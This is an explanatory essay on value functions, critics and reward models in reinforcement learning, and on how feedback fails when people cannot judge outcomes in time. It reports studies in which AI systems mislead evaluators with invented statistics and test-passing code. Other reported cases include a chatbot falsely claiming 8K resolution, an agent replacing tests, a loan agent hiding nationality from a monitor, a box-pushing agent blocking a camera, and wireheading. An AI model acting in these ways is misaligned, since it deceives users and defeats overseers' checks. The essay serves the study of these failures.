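# How learned value functions generalise beyond feedback people can give, and what this means for outer and inner alignment

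## Reward, learned value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score called the reward, and changes so as to score higher in future. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a situation or a plan. An agent that plans ahead uses this estimate to choose between plans it has not yet tried. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, the estimate matters most where people cannot tell in time whether an outcome was good. No reward then arrives to correct the estimate, and the agent acts on it even though the case is unlike those it learned from. Researchers commonly divide alignment into two problems, giving the right reward and getting the system to adopt it. It is less clear whether this division holds where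 people cannot judge outcomes in time.

### From reward to value

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t, which contains everything about the present that is relevant to the future. It takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and moves to the next state, s_{t+1}. In chess the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions.

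A sacrifice in chess earns nothing on the move itself, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to action. The quantity that the agent should maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen, so the agent has a mild reason to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

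The value function is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy:

V_π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

The E stands for an average, since both the environment and the policy may involve chance. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. The advantage of that action, Q − V, is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would do on average.

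The return from this step equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state:

V_π(s) = E[r + γV_π(s′)]

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's own choices, where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s:

V*(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] }

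Suppose an agent moves through three rooms in a row with an exit beyond the last, and stepping through the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the rooms are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Only the final step is rewarded, but the values rise towards the exit. With γ = 1, all three rooms have the value 1, so a short route no longer has a higher value than a long one.

### Learning values from experience

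Anyone who knows exactly how the environment behaves can solve the Bellman equation by calculation. An agent without that knowledge has to estimate. One way is to play to the end, add up the rewards and move the estimate for each visited state towards the total. This Monte Carlo method uses only rewards that really occurred, but single episodes vary a great deal and the agent has to wait for each one to finish. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step:

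V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the sum r + γV(s′) is the target. Suppose the estimate V(s) is 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0, and it arrives in a state whose estimated value is 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the estimate. With η = 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of that gap, so the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.022 = 0.522.

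The value rose even though the reward was zero, because the target includes another estimate. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. If the 0.8 was too high, part of that error is now in V(s), and it will stay there until rewards from later states bring the 0.8 down and further updates pass the correction back to V(s). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that temporal-difference targets still underlie deep Q-networks, the critics of actor-critic methods and many of the advantage estimates used to train language models.

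In a small problem the agent can keep a table with one entry per state. Realistic problems rule that out. A passage of ten tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 10^47 sequences, and almost none of them will ever come up twice. The agent therefore uses a neural network V_w with adjustable parameters w, and each update changes the parameters:

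w ← w + η[r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s)]∇V_w(s)

The last factor gives the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the value at s. Unlike with a table, an update at one state also shifts the values of other states, because they share the parameters, and the network returns a value for every input, including states for which the agent never received any reward. The reward history alone does not determine those values, because many different functions fit it. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions with a table, but can diverge with a neural network.

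### Planning with a critic

An agent's critic is the part that computes the value function. In a model-based actor-critic agent, the actor proposes an action or a longer plan, the world model predicts what would happen if the agent carried it out, and the critic assigns a value to the predicted result. If the value is low, the actor proposes something else, and after some number of proposals the agent carries out the one with the highest value. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero work broadly in this way, though AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, while MuZero learns its own world model.

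A plan of n steps typically gets the score

r̂_0 + γr̂_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r̂_(n−1) + γ^n V(ŝ_n)

where the hats mark predictions. Suppose that neither of two one-step plans earns anything on the way, and that they lead to states which the critic values at 0.8 and 0.6. At γ = 0.9 the plans score 0.72 and 0.54, and the agent carries out the first. If it turns out badly, the reward signal lowers the estimate for next time. The rejected plan supplies no reward at all, so if the critic undervalued it, nothing in this episode exposes the mistake.

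The reward function usually plays no direct part in the agent's choice, because the reward comes after the outcome and the agent has only predictions when it decides. But a chess program that searches to checkmate can use the true result, and an engineer who has written the reward function as code over states can run that code on an imagined state. Neither is possible when the reward depends on a person's judgement of the real outcome, or when the consequences that matter come after the point where the look-ahead stops.

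### Reward function, reward model and value function

Writers on alignment often conflate the reward function, the reward model and the value function. The reward function is the rule or process that issues the reward, such as a line of code that checks for checkmate, a program that tests whether an answer is correct, or a person who presses a button. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements, such as which of two answers people preferred, and its score replaces those judgements as the reward signal. The value function estimates how much reward is still to come.

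When training a chatbot, developers may fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then use it to score each finished answer. A critic predicts that score partway through the answer. If the reward model overrates flattery, a critic that predicts its scores perfectly will overrate flattery too. The critic can also make errors of its own, such as predicting a high score for an answer that the reward model then scores low.

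The names do not always match the roles. Some authors call the critic a "learned reward model", and the same network can change roles. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary training run on mathematics, froze it, calibrated its output and continued to train the language model with that output as the only reward. With answers limited to 5,120 tokens, rounding the output to a yes-or-no verdict worked as well as training with a real answer-checker. Using the output as a continuous score first raised performance above that of the supervised run, but performance then fell back. The critic had been trained as a value function, but once frozen it served as a reward model, and new rewards no longer corrected it.

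### Language models with and without a critic

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. For years the leading method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic estimates a value at every token, and PPO uses the changes in value to assign credit to individual tokens for the final reward.

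Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a good step in a failed proof is penalised as much as the mistake that made the proof fail.

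| Method | What stands in for value in training | Where an estimate exists |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A learned critic | At every token |
| VinePPO | Average reward of fresh continuations from a point in the answer | At sampled points in the answer |
| GRPO, and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division | Average reward of a group of answers | At the prompt |
| RLOO (Reinforce Leave-One-Out) | The group average without the answer in question | At the prompt |
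| DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) | Nothing; it trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Nowhere |

Further variants keep GRPO's group average but change other parts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that GSPO, for example, reweights whole answers instead of reweighting single tokens as GRPO does.

Developers moved away from critics quickly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as the dominant approach so far, but says recent work uses critic-free methods. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Developers cited memory use, simplicity and the critic's unreliable estimates. According to *GRPO-λ* (2025), those estimates are unreliable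 partly because the critic has to catch up with a language model that has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins.

Researchers have since begun discussing critics again. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few sampled attempts, and GRPO caught up or overtook it as the number grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 attempts per update. With a simulated running robot and episodes of 200 steps, two of the three PPO versions were still ahead at 65,536. On long tasks in a computer terminal the two methods tied, but each setting had only one training run. Critics helped mainly when the computing budget was small. *Bringing Value Models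 Back* (2026) also favours critics and proposes generative ones. It found that these improve more with model size than the usual kind.

Having a critic does not guarantee good values, even on familiar material. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a language model at intermediate points in its answers, sampled many continuations from each point and counted how often they succeeded. The success rate often jumped or collapsed from one step to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved. Part of their explanation is a piece of algebra. If R is the final reward and v_1, …, v_T are the critic's predictions along one answer, with mean v̄, then

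average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the v_t

Training on one shared final reward therefore penalises the critic for varying its predictions within a single answer. This cannot be the whole cause, because with enough sampled answers, predicting the true success rates still gives the smallest squared error. Li and colleagues also point to neighbouring states, which differ by one token and change the network's weights in nearly the same direction. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated points per answer, its error fell by 36 per cent at 30 per cent of the way through the answer, by 11 per cent at 60 per cent, and by 21 per cent at 90 per cent.

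A model without a critic still has a value function in the mathematical sense, because every policy has an expected return from every state, whether or not anything computes it. In GRPO, the group average approximates that return for the prompt. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that a signal akin to value passes through the training gradients, even in methods that have no critic. But GRPO calculates each group average afresh from the rewards that answers actually received, so the average does not extend to new prompts or to cases where no reward is available.

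Such a model carries only its policy into new situations. The same is true of most language models trained with PPO, because developers normally use the critic only during training. A model may still weigh options in its written reasoning, and its network may contain something that works like a critic, but this is a hypothesis that someone would have to test for the particular model. Arguments about an agent that ranks plans with a separate critic apply to today's language models only to the extent that the hypothesis is true.

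### The first definitions of outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer alignment and inner alignment for a different set-up, which does not require reinforcement learning. A training process, the base optimiser, adjusts a network to do well on a base objective such as expected return. The trained network may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. If training produces no mesa-optimiser, the inner problem in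 this sense does not arise.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new cases the system pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training reward.

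Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of AI that learns in the way he thinks the brain does, adapted the terms "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" to actor-critic agents. He uses outer misalignment to mean that the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want. An example, usually called specification gaming, is a coding agent that earns full marks by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Inner misalignment means that the value function departs from the reward function on unfamiliar plans, which he treats as roughly the same as goal misgeneralisation. His example is people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the learned value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and people act on the value function's score.

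Byrnes's reward function corresponds to the base objective of Hubinger and colleagues, and his value function to their mesa-objective, but the two versions describe different systems. For Hubinger and colleagues, the inner objective arises unplanned inside a trained network, and the base objective no longer affects what the network does once training ends. In Byrnes's version, programmers build in the value function, or critic, on purpose, and rewards keep adjusting it while the agent acts. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution and the trained network to the human brain, whereas Byrnes compares training to learning within one lifetime and the programmers' source code, which includes the reward function, to the genome. Later writers have defined the split in other ways. Most of the argument about value functions and missing feedback uses Byrnes's version, in which an error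 in the critic lasts until a reward corrects it.

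## Outcomes that people cannot judge in time

An error in the critic lasts until a reward corrects it. A chess program gets its reward from the rules of the game, but many other agents depend on people, who need time, knowledge and a view of what happened before they can judge. Evaluable feedback means the judgements people can give on a plan or its outcome in time for training or a decision. The same outcome can therefore be evaluable for one purpose and not for another. Five-year survival in a trial of a cancer treatment can guide later research, but doctors cannot use it to choose a treatment for the patients in that trial.

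### Delayed reward and missing reward

A chess game may run for eighty moves before either player receives a reward. Temporal-difference learning can handle this delay because the reward always arrives eventually, so the last update of every game uses the true result instead of an estimate.

Suppose that an agent advises a government on where people may build houses, and that the main effects of each decision take thirty years to appear. If the government makes one such decision a year, it will make twenty-nine more before it learns how the first turned out. The agent can keep bootstrapping in the meantime, but these updates can only make its estimates consistent with one another. For example, suppose the agent observes three successive states, with a reward of 0 between them and no record of what comes after. With γ = 0.9, the values 0.81c, 0.9c and c satisfy the Bellman equation on every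 observed step for any number c. The reward at the exit fixed c at 1 in the example of the three rooms, but here c could equally be 0.2 or −1, and the network's estimates depend on its starting weights and on what it learned from other cases.

Discounting does not solve this problem, because it makes the agent largely ignore distant outcomes without giving it any judgement of them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 a year, a reward thirty years away counts for about 4 per cent as much as an immediate one.

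Developers seldom leave the reward blank, because the update requires a number. They may enter 0, use an early indicator such as the number of building permits, or ask an expert today how well the decision will turn out. If they enter 0, the critic learns that the decision has no long-run effect. An expert's forecast is a real reward signal, and the critic can learn to predict it well, but it then learns which decisions look good at the time. So when the long-run reward is missing, developers often train the critic on a reward for something else. Researchers can study this substitution within weeks, and most experiments on evaluators study it.

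### Why judgements fail

Some outcomes are hard to judge because they are delayed, and others because people cannot readily understand them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as a case of delayed effects, but it also lists machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins and the internal activations of a neural network. Evaluators can inspect these immediately, but they lack the skill or time to make sense of them. In the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought Move 37 was a blunder, and only the rest of the game showed how good it was. Go has an exact rule for who has won, so players could use the result to correct their judgment. Without such a rule, people cannot tell whether a plan they don't understand is brilliant or bad.

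An evaluator can also be competent and careful but wrong about the facts. A shopper asks a chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, is wrongly told that it does, and gives the conversation five stars before the television arrives. Someone watching a robot through a camera will miss whatever the robot does after it blocks the lens. False beliefs and partial views are harder to notice than delay or complexity, because the evaluator does not realise anything is missing and gives a confident score. The agent may also have caused the false belief.

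Sometimes people have no settled view for the evaluator to apply. Suppose a future AI system controls vast computing resources and has to choose which programs to run. Some might simulate people leading happy lives. Whether it would be good to run them depends on whether such programs have experiences and on what makes an experience worth having. People disagree about both, and their present idea of consciousness may turn out to be confused. Neither a complete and accurate description of every program nor waiting to see what the programs do would settle the matter. For now, an honest evaluator would have to answer "I don't know", which gives the critic nothing to learn from.

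People may judge an irreversible outcome quickly and correctly, but too late for the judgement to help. Leike and colleagues give the examples of a cooking robot that uses a poisonous ingredient and a personal assistant that sends an email it should never have written. They conclude that the agent has to learn about such states without visiting them. Someone must then judge the plan by predicting its outcome. Several obstacles can also occur together, as when a gene released into an ecosystem has late and complex effects and may be impossible to recall.

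### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes models correct or only makes them look correct. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could check the human evaluators' judgements as well as the model's answers. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems.

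Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each of the two tasks, reading and programming, and had people judge the model's output from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. The reading evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

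| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely moved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote. Evaluators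 spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. The reward model never received the story, so it could not have recognised a right answer. The language model received only about the first 480 tokens, which in some 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer those questions correctly. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

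They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They blame the missing text for the original result, but the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, because when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test what difference this made. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges in a hurry cannot check long texts either, though their paper had not mentioned this.

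The critique removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It does not undermine the finding that people who could read the passage approved more wrong answers after this training than before. Both sets of results also fit a simpler explanation, that training improved accuracy when the source of the reward could check the answer and improved persuasion when it could not.

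### Judging before and after the outcome

A shopper's rating at the end of a conversation is a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness that a chatbot can exploit, because what the chatbot says shapes the forecast. The paper compares the foresight value, which is the person's expected benefit according to what they believe after the conversation, with the hindsight value, which is the expected benefit according to a world model that has not seen the conversation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a television has the feature a buyer needs, but the chatbot has convinced the buyer that the chance is 90 per cent. If the purchase is worth 1 with the feature and −1 without it, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. False claims raise the foresight value directly,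 but they can change the hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a simulated customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the result, and an evaluator gave feedback only after that. In training, the evaluator was also a language model, standing in for a person. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A suitable product bought for $1,000 therefore scored 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one cost $800.

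During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people shopped for products that had to meet an assigned requirement. Participants rated the service immediately, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the service again and chose whether to keep the purchase.

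| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so from these alone a developer would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The study supports Wen and colleagues' general worry with a different design and does not depend on their code. However, the hidden fact was easy to check, because the product table showed whether the television had 8K resolution. For a building policy, the simulator would have to generate thirty years of events, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulation. They argue that the method works even when the world model makes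 mistakes, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort outcomes that do not depend on its words. That removes a motive for deception, but a simulator that wrongly predicts a housing surplus will still reward the wrong policy.

### Giving the evaluator help

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks too complex for one person to assess. The user first trains an agent on tasks they can judge alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which in turn helps evaluate the next. In their example, the final agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and another follows the development of the characters. The user judges the novel from these reports, and that judgement becomes the reward. Each assistant was trained in the same way, on a narrower task that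 a person could check.

The method assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. In mathematics, for example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a large network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone can verify a proposed trip by following it. Leike and colleagues write such a problem as ∃x φ(x), where the agent has to find some x and the user only has to check that φ(x) is true. With an assistant, the user can also handle problems of the form ∃x∀y φ(x, y). The agent proposes x, the assistant looks for the y most likely to make φ(x, y) false, and the user checks φ for that one pair. Further layers of assistants add further alternations of ∃ and ∀, so in principle the user can settle questions far beyond what they could check alone.

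Two weaknesses concern the assistants themselves. If the user forgets to have some aspect of the work assessed, the agent may do anything with that aspect. Mistakes may also build up from one layer to the next. If five layers were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent and went uncaught, all five would be right only 77 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can reduce such errors, and present the whole scheme as a research direction that may not succeed.

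In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is capable. The formula ∃x∀y φ(x, y) also fits debate, and Leike and colleagues credit the formula to Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on reading questions with judges who had not seen the whole story. Wen and colleagues followed this design by withholding the story from their reward model, but Khan's judges also had a tool that marked which quotations came from the text, and in the debates an opponent could answer back. Without those aids, a judge can rely only on how convincing an argument sounds.

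According to Wen and colleagues, most work on assisting evaluators, including debate, had not been tested on subtle errors that mislead people. Even if these methods work well, the argument has to end in something the person can check, such as a line of the story in the reading task. A debate about a building policy can expose bad arithmetic or a neglected study, but nobody can yet check the policy's effects thirty years from now. Debaters may agree on every fact about which programs to run on vast computing resources and still leave the judge without a standard for choosing among them. These methods therefore help most when a question is complex or when people hold false beliefs about facts that someone could look up.

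### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach. They accept that people will fail to detect some bad plans and try to prevent the agent from learning them. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

so an action can gain from later consequences that nobody foresaw. MONA replaces the value term with an overseer's approval:

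r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looked sensible to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and ran it against those tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being valid, and the program then scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the tests with the total reward, 1.4 or 1.9, so it reinforces the trivial ones. MONA credits them only with the 0.9 they earn for validity, so it doesn't favour the trivial ones. Both agents in the experiment trained on the same rewards for each step. Consistent with this example, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward, while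 the MONA agent wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant doubtfully. The monitor almost never flagged this. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without using nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers think the model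 already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The penalty therefore probably did not cause the concealment, although the reward for correct decisions encouraged it.

The method could work even when the approval was inaccurate. In a small simulated world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could earn double the reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead itself to do the task, which made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a setting at which it pushed in one box without blocking the camera.

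Keeping approval independent of outcomes mattered much more. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the decision, and its result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. Expert forecasters could cause a similar failure. If the overseer asked a prediction market how much reward a summary would earn, traders might spot the hidden signal and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

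This result appears to contradict Liang and colleagues, who improved training by showing evaluators the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and argue that foresight, combined with other protections, will be safer for systems far more capable than people. The disagreement depends largely on whether the recorded outcome can be trusted. A chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution, so checking the television corrects a false impression. In the loan task, the record rewarded the forbidden use of nationality, and in the box task, the agent could interfere with the record, so seeing more of those outcomes made training worse.

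MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that returns the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot could still flatter the user in one reply. MONA would also rule out most plans like Move 37, since an overseer who thought the move was a blunder would not approve it. Farquhar and colleagues offered MONA for future systems whose strategies people cannot follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

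MONA helps with late and irreversible outcomes because the overseer can give approval before they happen. The agent then depends on the overseer's forecast instead of on values learned from outcomes. People cannot rate every step of a long training run, so developers may fit a reward model to the approvals they collect, and that model has to extrapolate to steps nobody rated. People with no settled view can still approve or reject a plan, but they will be guessing, and training will treat their guess like any other reward.

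## Matching the reward signal and generalising from it

A critic learns from whatever number it receives as reward, whether that number records a real outcome or an overseer's guess. It matches the reward signal if its predictions are close to the returns that follow in the kinds of cases that earned reward in training. It generalises by assigning values to all other cases. A critic can match its rewards almost perfectly and still assign values to new cases that its designers would consider wrong.

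Matching is an average. Let D be the distribution of training cases, and let G(x) be the return that follows in case x. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

L(V) = average over cases x from D of (V(x) − G(x))²

If one case makes up a share p of the training distribution, its error can be at most √(L/p), because a larger error would push the average above L. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and L is 0.001. The critic can then be wrong by at most 0.1 in a case that makes up a tenth of training, but by as much as 1, the whole range, in a case that comes up one time in a thousand. If a case never comes up, p is 0 and the formula gives no limit. Testing the critic on fresh cases from D does not help, because this measures matching again.

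### A report that its reader believes

Suppose an assistant writes factual reports, and a reader rates each claim 1 if they believe it and 0 if they don't. Let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let b be 1 if the reader believes it and 0 otherwise. In training, readers have time to check everything, so they believe exactly the true claims, and t always equals b. The value functions V_1 = t and V_2 = b therefore both predict every rating without error.

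| Claim | Occurs in training | V_1 = t | V_2 = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| False and not believed | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| True and not believed | No | 1 | 0 |
| False and believed | No | 0 | 1 |

Now the assistant has to forecast what a building policy will do to rents over thirty years. It could make a convincing but false claim, with t = 0 and b = 1. V_1 gives this claim 0 and V_2 gives it 1. If the assistant chooses by V_2, it will prefer the false claim to a true one that the reader would doubt. A million more checked claims would not change this, because both functions would predict the reward for each one correctly.

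If the right function is the one that agrees with the reward, then the right function for the forecast depends on which of three possible answers counts as the reward. The reader's rating today would be 1, which agrees with V_2. A rating in thirty years, once the facts are known, would be 0, which agrees with V_1. A careful reader who knows that they cannot check the claim would answer "I don't know", which agrees with neither function. Developers can specify that they want the critic to predict the rating in thirty years, but that does not give them any such ratings to train it on.

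A single training example in which the reader believes a false claim would distinguish the two functions, provided that whoever gives the reward knows the claim is false. If the deceived reader gives the reward, it is 1 and training favours V_2. Hindsight feedback helped in Liang and colleagues' shopping study because the evaluators already knew the outcome.

### Ambiguity in the reward signal

The assistant's reward comes at the end of a chain of events. A claim is true, the reader checks it and comes to believe it, the reader clicks a rating, and the software stores a 1. In training, each event reliably follows from the one before, so the rewards are consistent with a critic that values any one of them. Similarly, if lies are reliably caught in training, the penalties are consistent with a critic that penalises either lying or getting caught.

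Ambiguity can also arise because nobody has decided what the reward should be in a new case. Suppose two ideas of helpfulness agree on every request in training, but differ on whether to copy a person's mind into a computer. According to one, this would help the person, and according to the other it would kill them. If the developers don't know which is right, they have no answer to put at the start of the chain.

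Byrnes treats both problems as ambiguity in the reward signal. He reasons that the chain causes trouble only when its links don't coincide, which happens only in cases unlike those in training. As long as readers believe all the true claims and no others, it makes no difference whether the critic assigns high value to truth or to belief. In both problems, several value functions fit the past rewards but assign different values to a new case.

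This is a good reason to describe them together, but the remedies differ. Developers who know the facts can stage a case in which a link breaks, for example by giving the reader a false source and then scoring the assistant on the truth. They cannot do this for copying minds, because they have no correct score to give. Staged cases also fail at the last link. A critic that values the stored number itself matches every reward that could arrive, because the stored number is the reward. An agent with such a critic may try to take control of its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. The critic would correctly predict a high reward for this, which means that predicting reward better can make a critic worse for its designers' purposes.

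### What a critic should predict

Byrnes points out that calling the critic the part of the agent that predicts reward, as people often do, describes its purpose and not its output. A code comment saying that the network's output should predict reward does not affect that output. Byrnes expects the predictions to be fairly accurate in familiar cases and usually inaccurate in unfamiliar ones, with exceptions on both sides. The agent chooses its plans using the critic's actual output, whether or not it predicts reward accurately.

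Even a perfect critic would not return the same numbers as the reward function, because value includes future reward. In the three-room example, the first room has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.81. Reward can also be high when the resulting state has low value, as when a firm sells all its machines and has a record income this year but none afterwards. A correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation, so Byrnes's inner misalignment has to mean that the critic departs from the expected sum of rewards.

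That sum also depends on what the agent will do and how the world will respond. A critic may undervalue a building policy because the world model wrongly predicts a housing surplus, even though the critic would score the real outcome as the designers would. Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the error came from the world model or the critic. In the report-writing example, an assistant that uses V_1 still has to estimate whether its forecast is true, and may get this wrong.

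### Feedback that treats means as ends

The people who give feedback can also mix up reward and value. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for the health benefit she expects later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward model that confuses reward and value even slightly can lead an agent to the worst possible result.

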